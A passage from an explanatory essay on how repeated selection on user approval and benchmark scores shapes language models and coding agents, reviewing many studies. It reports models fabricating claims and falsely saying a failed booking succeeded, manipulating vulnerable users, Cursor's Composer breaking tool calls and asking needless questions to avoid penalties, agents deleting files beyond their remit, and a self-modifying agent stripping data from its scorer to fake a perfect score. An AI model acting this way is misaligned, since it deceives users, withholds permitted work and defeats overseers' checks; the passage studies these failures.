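| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 55.4%, 57.5% | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| Social media: disinformation | Llama | 52.8%, 52.4% | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | Qwen | 55.4%, 57.5% | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | Llama | 52.8%, 52.4% | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |

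Nine of the ten pairs of model and content worsened under both methods. The most striking increase was in Qwen's social media posts, where text feedback raised the number containing disinformation from about 17 in 1,024 to 49. Llama's disinformation on social media fell, even though its posts also became more popular.

El and Zou's examples are mostly small embellishments. The untrained model's pitch for a watch case didn't mention the case's material. Rejection fine-tuning added a promise of "high-quality materials", and text feedback added a promise of silicone, which the product description never mentioned. In a post about a bombing in Quetta, the model trained with text feedback changed the article's "at least 78" deaths to 80. These additions resemble zeal more than GPT-4o's flattery did.

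El and Zou's abstract makes the gains and harms look more closely linked than they were. It reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the first is Llama's result under rejection fine-tuning and the second is under text feedback. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism. Only the social media figures, a 7.5% gain and 188.6% more disinformation, come from the same model and method. Even there, the 7.5% gain is in percentage points of win rate, while the 188.6% is a relative increase from a very low base.

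### How much of the harm came from winning

Qwen's sales pitches don't fit well with the idea that models won by deceiving. Rejection fine-tuning barely raised their win rate, but misrepresentation rose by 57%, from about 9 pitches in 1,024 to about 15. That difference could easily be chance. If it is real, training made the model misrepresent products more often without making it more persuasive.

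Where models did gain votes, deception can explain only a small part of the gain. On social media, text feedback increased Qwen's flagged posts by about 32 per 1,024. Even if an invented figure had turned each of those contests from an even chance into a certain win, Qwen's win rate would have risen by only 1.6 percentage points, and it actually rose by 7.5. Most of the gain must have come from other changes in the writing, which the inventions may just have accompanied.

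Some of the harm may also have come from fine-tuning itself. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) reports that training models on posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, made them less truthful, but training on the same amount of Reddit data had a similar effect. El and Zou could have checked for such an effect by training another copy of each model on randomly chosen pitches. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the change came from the audience's preferences.

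El and Zou repeated the experiment with a second simulated audience, whose members were described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models gained votes again. Populism and misrepresentation increased for both models under both methods, but the other results were mixed. Flagged content fell in seven of the 20 comparisons, compared with two for the first audience.

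The second experiment also shows how noisy the measurements are. An untrained model should behave the same way whichever audience later judges it, but the rate of disinformation in untrained Llama's posts was 7.78% in the first experiment and 5.86% in the second. Its apparent improvement after training may therefore be mostly due to an unusually high starting rate. Qwen's increase under text feedback looks more reliable, because the trained model reached 4.79% both times, from starting rates of 1.66% and 2.70%.

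The flags are rather crude measures of harm. For disinformation, El and Zou asked GPT-4o only whether a message contained numbers that the source didn't explicitly give. According to one of the articles, the French Open had been at Roland Garros since 1928, so a 2010 post that correctly said "for over 80 years" would count as disinformation, while a lie without numbers would not. El and Zou checked 20 messages by hand for each of the five flags, and agreed with GPT-4o on 18 for four of the flags and on 16 for unsafe encouragement. But ten unflagged pitches and ten flagged ones are too few to show whether GPT-4o wrongly flags, say, one honest pitch in a hundred, which would be enough to account for Qwen's entire starting rate of misrepresentation.

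Only one comparison used human raters. El and Zou showed 38 people pairs of Llama's sales pitches for 49 products, with one pitch from the untrained model and one from the model trained with text feedback. The raters chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to the 55.9% in the simulation. El and Zou calculate that chance alone would produce a result at least this lopsided about once in 6,400 attempts, but this overstates the certainty because it treats the 925 choices as independent, even though the same people judged the same 49 pairs. Still, the result suggests that the simulated shoppers' preferences were fairly realistic. It doesn't show that people reward deception, because at a rate of 2.6%, only about one of the 49 trained pitches would have been misleading.

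All these results come from a single round of training, so they can't show whether the shift would grow with more rounds. El and Zou also ran into a check on this kind of selection. When they tried to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, OpenAI accepted the jobs on sales and social media but rejected the one on election material as unsafe.

### The arithmetic of repeated rounds

A developer could repeatedly collect new votes on the trained model's messages and train on the winners. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out the long-run result of such a loop. They had in mind image generators such as Midjourney, which offers four pictures for each request. Users pick one to enlarge, and the enlarged pictures end up in datasets that other developers can train on.

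In their model, every output x has a reward r(x), which measures how much people like it. A user who sees K outputs picks one at random, but with a bias towards the better ones:

chance of picking x = e^r(x) ÷ (sum of e^r over all K outputs)

With two outputs this is the Bradley-Terry rule that Chatbot Arena uses. If the pool of outputs is very large and the next model learns to reproduce the chosen ones perfectly, then

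new probability of x = old probability of x × e^r(x) ÷ (average of e^r over all outputs)

The division only makes the probabilities add up to one. It scales every output's probability by the same factor, so it cancels when we compare two kinds of output by their odds.

Suppose 2% of a coding agent's answers are overzealous, and users like these answers slightly better, so their odds against the other answers grow 1.5-fold in each round. On Arena's scale, that would be a lead of about 70 points. The odds start at 0.02 ÷ 0.98 = 0.0204. Five rounds multiply them by 1.5⁵ = 7.6, to 0.155, or about 13% of all answers. Ten rounds multiply them by 57.7, to 1.18, or 54%. By the fifteenth round, the share is 90%. Most users would barely notice the first few rounds, when the share rises by only a percentage point or two each time.

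The share of overzealous answers grows more slowly with smaller pools. A user with the same taste who sees only two answers, one of each kind, picks the overzealous one 60% of the time. If developers train on such choices, the share reaches only about 5% after five rounds and 11% after ten. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) likewise treats the number of candidates as a measure of how strongly a developer selects.

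Majority voting, as in El and Zou's experiment, speeds up the growth further. If 20 people each have a 60% chance of preferring the overzealous answer and decide independently, that answer wins about 81% of the time. Twenty personas played by one model are hardly independent, so the real effect would be weaker.

Ferbach and colleagues also connect the loop to reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers who use that method usually penalize the model for moving away from its starting point, and a coefficient β sets the size of the penalty. In the large-pool limit, t rounds of retraining on chosen outputs give the same model as one round of reinforcement learning with β = 1/t, so the penalty after ten rounds is effectively a tenth of what it was after one.

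The rule is a special case of Price's equation, with e^r in place of w. Average popularity rises fastest when outputs differ most in popularity, so progress slows as selection uses up the variation, as in a closed flock. Ferbach and colleagues prove that only the most popular of the outputs the first model could produce remain at the end. The same limit applied to the minister promoting from a fixed set of juniors, but it is looser for a language model, which gives nearly every possible text at least a tiny probability.

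### Mixing in fixed data

A developer can restrain the loop by adding the same fixed data, such as text written by people or outputs from the original model, to the training data in every round. The next table continues the coding agent example, with fixed data in which 2% of the answers are overzealous.

| Share of fixed data in each round | Overzealous answers after 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | Eventually |
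|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 54% | 100% |
| 10% | 10% | 31% | 71% |
| 20% | 7% | 17% | 42% |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.7% | 3.8% |

Fixed data lower what breeders call heritability. The tipping point here is one-third of the mixture. At that level, the chosen answers make up the other two-thirds, and two-thirds of 1.5 is 1, so the overzealous answers only replace themselves. Their share stays close to where it started if there is more fixed data, and grows for many rounds before it settles if there is less.

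Ferbach and colleagues prove that, in general, training on such mixtures still makes a model's outputs better liked than those of the starting model. They also prove that the model stays within a fixed distance of the starting point if the chosen outputs make up less than 1/K of the training data. That limit is half for choices between two outputs and a quarter for Midjourney's four pictures.

Their theory assumes that users' tastes stay the same. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) instead lets users' preferences change along with the model. This adds the risk that both drift together, although fixed data still have a stabilizing effect. Such drift could remove the limit that fixed tastes place on zeal.

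Developers also train on outputs from each other's models. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, extend the theory to two models that do this. The preferences of one model's users then affect both models, and keeping more of the outputs those users like can make their own model match their preferences less in the long run. Zhang and colleagues prove that the two models stabilize if each round of training includes enough real data.

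### Experiments with several rounds

Ferbach and colleagues ran ten rounds with an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, including airplanes. In each round the generator produced 50,000 pictures, and a program that simulated users' choices kept 2,500 of them. When the simulated users liked airplanes, the generator ended up producing almost only airplanes.

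In another run, the simulated users preferred pictures that an image classifier could identify with confidence, whatever the class. The mix of classes still became increasingly uneven, because some classes are easier to recognize than others. When real pictures made up two-thirds of the training data, the classes stayed roughly balanced, and the reward rose and then levelled off. In similar experiments on the same pictures, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a limited amount of real data was not enough when some of the choices were deliberately hostile.

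In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues started with a version of Llama that Meta had already trained to be safe. They let it talk to simulated users, who gave each conversation a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and trained it to produce more of what users liked and less of what they disliked. They then repeated the process with each new version.

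Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme as training continued. In one setting, the model was supposed to book a ticket but its booking tool always failed. Users disliked hearing about the error and couldn't see the tool, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, it learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence. Williams and colleagues report similar results in preliminary experiments with a variant of expert iteration, a method closely related to rejection fine-tuning.

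This is much better evidence of escalation than El and Zou's single round, but Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour. They defend this design by showing that only a few such users are needed. When just 2% of users responded well to manipulation, the model learned to recognize them from what they said about themselves. It behaved normally with everyone else, so a developer who looked at the average conversation would find little wrong.

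Mixing in safety data throughout training did little to stop the harmful behaviour, which seems to contradict the theory. One possible reason is that the fixed data in Ferbach and colleagues' theoretical model cover the same situations as the chosen outputs, whereas a general safety dataset may contain nothing about failed bookings. The safety data did improve the trained model's scores on safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations before training worked somewhat better, but the trained model sometimes learned subtler forms of manipulation.

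*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) is the closest later test of El and Zou's idea. Small Qwen models acted as prosecutors in criminal trials from London's Old Bailey, using a fixed list of evidence for each case. A larger Qwen model played the juror and rated how likely it was to convict after each of three speeches. The reward depended almost entirely on how far this rating moved. During training, the prosecutor model repeatedly argued cases, and the software adjusted it towards the more successful speeches. Over 100 training steps, fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six.

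Training made both versions far more convincing. When a juror began with a 10% inclination to convict, the smaller Qwen model raised it by 49 percentage points before training and by 86 afterwards. Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 trials, allowing for the strength of each case. The tactics most closely associated with conviction included fabrication and misrepresentation, but also some honest ones, such as appeals to logic. The reward was the same for honest and dishonest tactics, so training could reinforce whichever were easiest to find.

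The trained models also became worse at recognizing their own fabrications, even when asked directly whether a claim was true, so some of their false claims were probably mistakes. Selection can favour such mistakes, as it favoured Smaldino and McElreath's careless laboratories. Teaching the models to detect fabrications did not reliably make them more honest. The best results came from combining a penalty for dishonest tactics with guidance about acceptable ones and a few honest examples. The same model served as juror and as judge of what counted as fabrication, which is a weakness of the experiment.

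Without this kind of training, competition may not make misaligned behavior more common over time. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) describes models that competed in a simulated market but were not trained on the results. By the paper's main measure, 12.6% of the models' 2,583 emails were deceptive or otherwise misaligned, but the rate fell as the simulation went on.

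Repeated training doesn't always make things worse. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of training, collecting new preferences and retraining the reward model each time. They were studying overoptimisation, in which a language model learns to exploit errors in the reward model to earn high scores for answers that people wouldn't like. Overoptimisation decreased over the rounds because each new set of preferences corrected some of those errors. Keeping the preference data from all earlier rounds helped most. Restarting the language model from its original version each time also worked reliably, whereas models that continued from later versions often failed to recover from early mistakes.

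But Wolf and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judges and treated its preferences as the truth. Their experiment shows that repeated rounds can bring a model closer to its judges' preferences. If the judges prefer invented details, a more accurate reward model will reward invention more reliably. Real customers might eventually correct this, since someone who buys a watch case will find out whether it is silicone. A simulated shopper never receives the case, but a company that trains continuously on live users, as the coding company Cursor does, can learn from some of their later complaints.

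## Cursor's coding models: continuous training on users' reactions

Cursor sells a code editor with built-in AI models and trains two of its own models on how users react to their work. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, repeated training on users' approval led to increasingly harmful behavior. At Cursor, it led to caution. At one point, a model asked questions to avoid writing code, because bad edits reduced its reward but inaction did not. Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that SpaceX bought the company in August 2026 and renamed the product Grok Build on 30 November.

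### A model that learned when to say nothing

The simpler of the two models, Cursor Tab, predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. It handles over 400 million requests a day. Wrong suggestions are distracting, and sometimes nobody could guess what the programmer will do next, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing.

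Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company trained this restraint into the model. In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing a suggestion is therefore worthwhile only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor's actual rule is more complicated and also depends on the suggestion's size.

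Cursor releases a version, collects users' acceptances and rejections, adjusts the model and releases it again. Each cycle takes about two hours. According to the company, the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the model mostly dropped suggestions they would have rejected. For example, if users used to accept 30 of every 100 suggestions, they would now see 79, accept 30 and reject 49 instead of 70.

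### A new version every five hours

Composer is Cursor's agent that edits files and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes training it in a similar way. Cursor serves a version to users, turns their reactions into rewards and updates the model's parameters. It then runs tests on the new version, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, and releases it to users if nothing has become significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day.

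The speed helps because reactions to an old version are a poorer guide to how the current one should change. Jackson and colleagues warn that training on outdated reactions would make it easier to reinforce a habit past the point where it is useful.

In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the share of edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and response times fell by 10.3%. Cursor reported these figures itself, without giving the number of users or a margin of error.

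Whether an edit stays in the code is a better measure than a thumbs-up, because it depends on what the user does with the work. But Cursor usually gets its feedback within an hour, so damage that a colleague discovers the next day probably won't count.

### Broken tool calls and needless questions

Composer reads files and runs commands by issuing tool calls, which are requests in a fixed format that the surrounding software carries out. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call. This let Composer avoid penalties on hard tasks by issuing invalid calls. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1 and Composer has a 30% chance of success. A proper attempt earns −0.4 on average, whereas an invalid call brings no penalty because the example is discarded.

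Jackson and colleagues write that Composer "figured out" this trick and broke its calls deliberately, which would make it an incentive effect. But selection could have produced the same habit without this insight. Each failed attempt makes similar attempts less probable. Because the probabilities of all possible responses must add up to one, responses left out of training, such as broken calls, then become more probable without being rewarded. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples. In the example, a broken call would now earn −1, which is worse than trying.

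Composer also began asking clarifying questions when an edit was risky. This second habit was harder to recognize as a fault, because Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous and to avoid overeager editing. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made. A question contains no code that a user could reject, and under this reward function it was always to Composer's advantage to ask more. Jackson and colleagues say that the rate of editing falls "precipitously" if left unchecked. Cursor noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilize the rate, but it hasn't published the original or the revised formula.

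Tab's rule limits the incentive to hold back, because showing a suggestion with a good chance of acceptance always improves the score. A rule that averages only over the edits the model makes can lack this limit. Suppose Composer faces four tasks, and the chances that the user will keep its edit are 90%, 70%, 50% and 30%. If it attempts all four, the average is 60%. Asking a question instead of attempting the hardest raises the average to 70%, avoiding the next hardest as well raises it to 80%, and attempting only the easiest raises it to 90%. Tab's rule would favor attempting all four.

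The falling rate of editing is an example of escalation in a commercial product, although the trait that grew was timidity. Comparing each version only with the previous one could easily miss such a trend. If every version edited 0.5% less often than the last, no single release would look alarming, but 33 releases in a week would reduce editing by 15%.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with among real users, because they want their work done and their complaints expose faults in the reward. That is plausible for broken tool calls, but a polite question may just look conscientious to users, and the company credits its monitoring with exposing the fault in this case.

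### Which rules favor zeal and which favor timidity

Tab's arithmetic works for other rewards too. Let a be the reward for an accepted action, b the penalty for a rejected one and c the reward for doing nothing, which is negative if inaction carries a penalty. Acting pays when

chance of acceptance > (b + c) ÷ (a + b)

| Accepted action | Rejected action | No action | Acting pays when the chance of acceptance is above |
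|---|---|---|---|
| +0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.15 | 10% |
| +0.75 | −0.25 | 0 | 25% |
| +0.75 | −0.75 | 0 | 50% |
| +0.75 | −2.25 | 0 | 75% |

The first rule counts only successes, so an agent loses nothing by trying, which favors zeal. Under the last rule, one rejection cancels three acceptances and doing nothing carries no penalty, so it favors timidity.

A rule can also favor zeal by accident if users don't notice what an agent has done. Suppose they spot only half of the edits they wouldn't want, and the other half count as accepted. Under Tab's rule, an unwanted edit then gets an average reward of 0.25 (half of 0.75 minus half of 0.25), so acting always has a higher expected reward than doing nothing. Cursor's rule produced restraint partly because programmers see every suggestion Tab makes, whereas they check an agent's changes to twenty files much less closely.

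Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, compared reward rules directly. They put small bugs into working programs, so they knew the smallest possible repair, and trained a small Qwen model to fix the bugs. When they rewarded only correctness, working repairs changed about 19% more of the code than necessary. When they also penalized unnecessary changes, the excess fell to 5%, and the model fixed 78.2% of the bugs instead of 73.5%.

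Under their penalty, a working repair that changed over 30% more of the code than necessary scored lower than one that didn't work. The model still made repairs, probably because leaving the bug in place also earned a negative reward. Composer received no negative reward for asking questions.

### Officials who avoid blame

Greiser and the alternate members of China's Central Committee had something to gain by going too far. Composer is in the position of an official who is safer doing less, because he has more to fear from a complaint than to gain from good work.

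In *Drive and Wave*, Prendergast (2021) studied the Los Angeles police after the Rampart corruption scandal. Oversight became stricter in 1998 and looser again in late 2002. Officers risked a complaint if they stopped a suspect, but not if they drove past and waved. Arrests per crime fell by 40% under the stricter system and returned to their original level when oversight loosened. The neighbouring Sheriff's Department, which did not have the same reforms, showed no such pattern.

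Arrests also fell more when nobody was likely to object to inaction. Arrests for drugs and prostitution, which rarely have a victim who complains, fell by almost 50%. For crimes with victims the fall was 29%, according to a summary by the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute. Arrests began to recover immediately after the reversal. The force could hardly have replaced its staff so quickly, which suggests that officers were responding to incentives. The fall wasn't necessarily all bad, because some of the missing arrests may have been unjustified.

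China's officials have recently had a similar problem. The Diplomat (2025) reports that Xi Jinping's anti-corruption campaign left many of them too afraid of missteps to make decisions. In *Frightened Mandarins*, Wang compared the timing of inspections between 2012 and 2017 and found a "chilling effect" on local officials. The government responded with rules that distinguish ordinary mistakes from corruption and disloyalty, which lowers the penalty for trying and failing. Cursor, by contrast, dealt with broken tool calls by penalizing evasion.

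### Later versions of Composer

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes tests for both faults. One uses questions that the model should answer without editing any code, and another uses ambiguous requests. During training, Cursor added rewards and penalties when it noticed bad habits, such as creating a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. The report's main results table gives only accuracy, so it doesn't show how restrained the model is.

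Composer 2.5 followed in May 2026, and some of its faults were closer to overzealousness. In one kind of exercise, Cursor removed a feature from a program, asked the model to rebuild it and checked the result with automatic tests. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the model found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover a deleted function's signature. In another case, the model decompiled a program to reconstruct part of it. The model was rewarded for passing the tests, and there was no user to object to its method.

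Cursor built both Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Restarting from Kimi K2.5 limits how much Composer 2.5 could inherit from Composer 2, although similar data or rewards could still produce the same habits.

The independent ranking that *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* cites covers Composer 2.5's performance, speed and cost, but not its restraint.

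### How often other coding agents overreach

Outside researchers have measured restraint in other agents, though not in Composer. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four products on harmless tasks that an agent could complete without exceeding its authority. For example, when asked to tidy a folder, three of the four also deleted an old file that held the only copy of some production credentials.

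Across 500 such scenarios, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI overreached in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the product and the model inside it. OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing, overreached in 0.2% to 4.5%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 overreached in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code and 1.1% inside OpenHands, so the software around a model can matter more than the model's training. OpenHands also completed the most tasks, although its figures exclude runs that timed out.

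*SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found overreach in 19.5% of 10,000 runs. This doesn't estimate the rate in ordinary use, because the study's software steered runs towards the kinds of scenario that most often caused overreach and added pressure to the requests. This time OpenHands had the worst result, 57.2% with the model GLM-5. The product again mattered more than the model, but which product looks cautious evidently depends on the test.

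Agents can write longer patches than people do without overreaching. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) examined 7,660 successful patches by 18 models. They removed each block of changed code in turn and reran the tests to see whether it was necessary. On a standard set of Python tasks, the typical model changed 2.33 times as many lines as human developers had, but most of the extra edits were tests and documentation. About 11% of the agents' blocks of code were unnecessary, compared with 14% of the developers'. Under a stricter check that did not rely only on the tests, the agents had the larger share of unnecessary blocks.

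On a second set of longer tasks, models that solved more tasks tended to leave more unnecessary code. The rank correlation between success and the share of code that was needed was −0.59. The Python tasks showed no clear relationship. If the pattern on the longer tasks holds elsewhere, an operator who keeps the model that solves the most tasks will also tend to keep one that writes more code than the task requires.

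## Keeping the agents that score best: self-improving and evolving agents

Cursor changes Composer by adjusting the model's parameters. A business that rents its model from another company usually can't do that, but it can copy, edit or delete the rest of the agent like any other file. This includes the system prompt, the tools, the code that connects them and sometimes a memory of earlier jobs. These parts affect an agent's zeal a good deal, as Qu and colleagues found when they tested the same Claude model inside different products.

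Suppose an operator tests ten versions of a system prompt on the same hundred tasks, keeps the one that completes the most, asks a model to write nine variations on it, and repeats the process. The model's parameters never change, but the breeder's equation still applies because the versions differ, the operator keeps one for its score, and the variations inherit much of its wording.

### A coding agent that rewrites itself

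Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) automated this cycle for coding agents in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so Zhang and colleagues test each change on a benchmark instead.

The system starts with a single agent, a Claude model with one tool for running commands and another for viewing and overwriting whole files. In each cycle, the system picks a parent from an archive of agents. A second model reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement. The parent writes this improvement into its own code, which produces a child. The system tests the child on ten tasks, then on more if it does well. A child enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, however low its score.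 About half of the children in the main experiment met that standard.

The rule for choosing parents gives each agent in the archive a weight:

weight = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 ÷ (1 + number of working children)

The first factor favours agents with high scores, and the second favours agents that the system has seldom tried. An agent's chance of becoming a parent is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights.

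| Score | Working children | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 0.10 |
| 40% | 0 | 0.27 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.05 |

The agent that scores 40% and has no children is 2.7 times as likely to become a parent as the agent that scores 50% and has four. Even the agent that scores 20% and has no children has about half the top scorer's chance.

After 80 cycles, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38%. Zhang and colleagues also tried three simpler methods.

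| Method | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always build on the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Let the first agent make every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always build on the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Building only on the current best agent did noticeably worse than keeping the whole archive. Two ancestors of the winning SWE-bench agent had scored lower than their parents, and stricter selection would have dropped them. In a closed flock of hens, selection uses up the variation, but the archive prevents that here.

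Some of the Polyglot gain was probably luck. The agent that scored 38% on 50 tasks scored 30.7% on the full benchmark, while the first agent's score hardly changed (14.0% and 14.2%). The winner's curse would produce this pattern. The SWE-bench result is weaker for a different reason, which is that the model proposing improvements could see the benchmark's hidden tests. However, that model was told to propose changes that would help with any program, and the winning SWE-bench agent also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the first agent's score.

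The amount of improvement that remains after a change of model varies greatly. When Zhang and colleagues switched to a newer Claude model, the first agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the winner solved 59.5%. The Polyglot winner lost nearly all its advantage over the first agent after the same switch (36.8% against 35.6%). An operator who upgrades the model may therefore keep a selected trait or lose most of it.

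These benchmarks count solved tasks, so they can't show whether the agents became more zealous. Zhang and colleagues found no sign of harmful behaviour, but they warn that over successive generations such a loop could amplify faults the benchmark doesn't measure.

### A perfect score without a repair

In a separate run, Zhang and colleagues gave the system a particular fault to fix. When the model's input grew very long, it sometimes wrote that it had used a tool when it hadn't, and invented the results. The researchers scored each new agent from 0 to 2 on how well it prevented this.

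One agent reached 1.67 through real improvements. Another reached a perfect 2 after only two changes in its lineage, but it still had the fault. It had removed information that the scoring program needed to detect the fault, despite an instruction not to. An operator who looked only at the scores would have kept the second agent and discarded the better one.

The agents could not see the scoring code while they were modifying themselves. Zhang and colleagues report that this kind of cheating was more common when agents could see the code. That suggests an incentive effect alongside selection, since the agents' changes evidently depended on what they could learn about the score. Unlike hens or Smaldino and McElreath's simulated laboratories, the agents also knew that their job was to improve.

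Later systems change how selection works. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how well whole branches of the family tree perform, much as Muir judged hens by their families. Zhang and colleagues had not let the agents change the archive or the rule for choosing parents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes a successor, Hyperagents, in which the procedure for making modifications can itself be modified. After the run with the perfect score, it seems risky to hand over that procedure without checking the results by other means.

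### Generosity among agents that knew the rules

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) describes an earlier experiment that selected agents for how rich they became. Groups of 12 agents played a donor game, each starting with 10 units. In every round the agents form pairs, and one agent in each pair may give some of its units to the other, which receives twice the amount given. If everyone gives, everyone grows rich, but an agent that gives away 5 of its 10 units is poorer than one that gives nothing.

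After 12 rounds, the richer half survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies, wrote their own and joined them, and the process continued for ten generations. Donors could see how their partner had behaved in the previous round, and how that partner's partner had behaved before that, so they could withhold gifts from misers. This gave them a way to counter the advantage misers might have when agents are selected on individual wealth, much as bullies can have an advantage when hens are selected on their own egg counts.

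With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, average wealth rose strongly over the generations in three runs out of five. In those three, the first generation gave away 50% to 54% of its units on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Wealth declined slightly in all five runs with GPT-4o and did not rise reliably with Gemini 1.5 Flash. The same survival rule therefore had different effects depending on the model, and even on the first few strategies the model happened to write.

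The experiment can't isolate the effect of selection. Vallinder and Hughes instructed the agents to maximize their wealth and told them that the best half would survive, so the agents could plan for selection. New agents also didn't copy the survivors faithfully. In the best Claude run they were often more generous than the agents whose advice they had read, and in the best GPT-4o run they were often less generous. The second part of Price's equation covers this kind of difference between a candidate and its successor. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they can't rule out that such a bias caused the rise.

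In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) tested newer models with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Four models wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies in response to three styles of prompt. A simulation then copied the more successful types in a population of 12 until only one type remained.

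When the three types started in equal numbers, cooperation won most often for ten of the 12 combinations of model and prompt, and the neutral type won most often for the other two. Zúñiga Bolívar also ran populations that started with eight aggressive agents out of 12, which would end up all aggressive 67% of the time by chance alone. They did so in only 12% to 65% of runs, so selection was working against aggression even from that start. When Zúñiga Bolívar also reversed 10% of all moves at random, aggression won up to 77% of runs. The reversals mostly cancelled the selection against aggression, presumably because a cooperative agent can't tell an accidental betrayal from a deliberate one.

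The strategies in this simulation never change, so selection can only choose among those the models wrote at the start. Zúñiga Bolívar also cites a study by Willis and colleagues, with hundreds of agents, in which newer models made outcomes worse. The two studies select agents in different ways, and nobody has yet shown which difference between them matters.

### Selection among agents that knew nothing about it

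*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that could not plan. The agents answered difficult arithmetic questions, had no memory, received no feedback and never learned what earned money. All used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts.

Each population had 20 agents, which started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. One market fined them 500 for a wrong answer. The other had no fine for mistakes but charged 1 unit for each token (a word or word fragment) they produced. When an agent went bankrupt, the program picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random, and a model rewrote that survivor's prompt "with variation" to create a replacement.

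At first, the average agent lost units at about the same rate in both markets. The average agent in the first market got 37% of its answers correct and lost about 215 units a round. The average agent in the second used 309 tokens and lost 209. At these rates, either would be bankrupt by the fifth round.

Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a control without money, which removed two random agents each round and gave their replacements prompts from random survivors. The table gives averages over ten runs of each kind, from round 1 to round 25.

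| Condition | Correct answers | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for mistakes | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| No selection | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

Accuracy in the control rose by 29 percentage points, though with only ten runs this could be chance. If the rise is real, the rewriting model tended to produce prompts that encouraged more careful work. The market with fines ended 27 points above the control, so selection may explain only about half of the market's improvement. Selection's true share is probably larger, because the control replaced agents more than twice as often, which gave the rewriting model more chances to change them.

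Selection in the other market decisively overcame this tendency. The surviving prompts included instructions such as "Silence is mandatory", and in eight runs out of ten every agent in the final round descended from a single founder. The agents became less accurate, even though correct answers were not penalized, because a model that writes out its working makes fewer mistakes but uses more tokens. An operator who selects for low token use therefore also gets more errors.

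This is good evidence that selection can keep pushing a trait in one direction even when no agent seeks advancement. But the agents that won under the token charge did less than their task required, which is the opposite of zeal. An operator who checked even a few answers would also have noticed the problem, since nine out of ten were wrong.

### Better scores and fewer refusals

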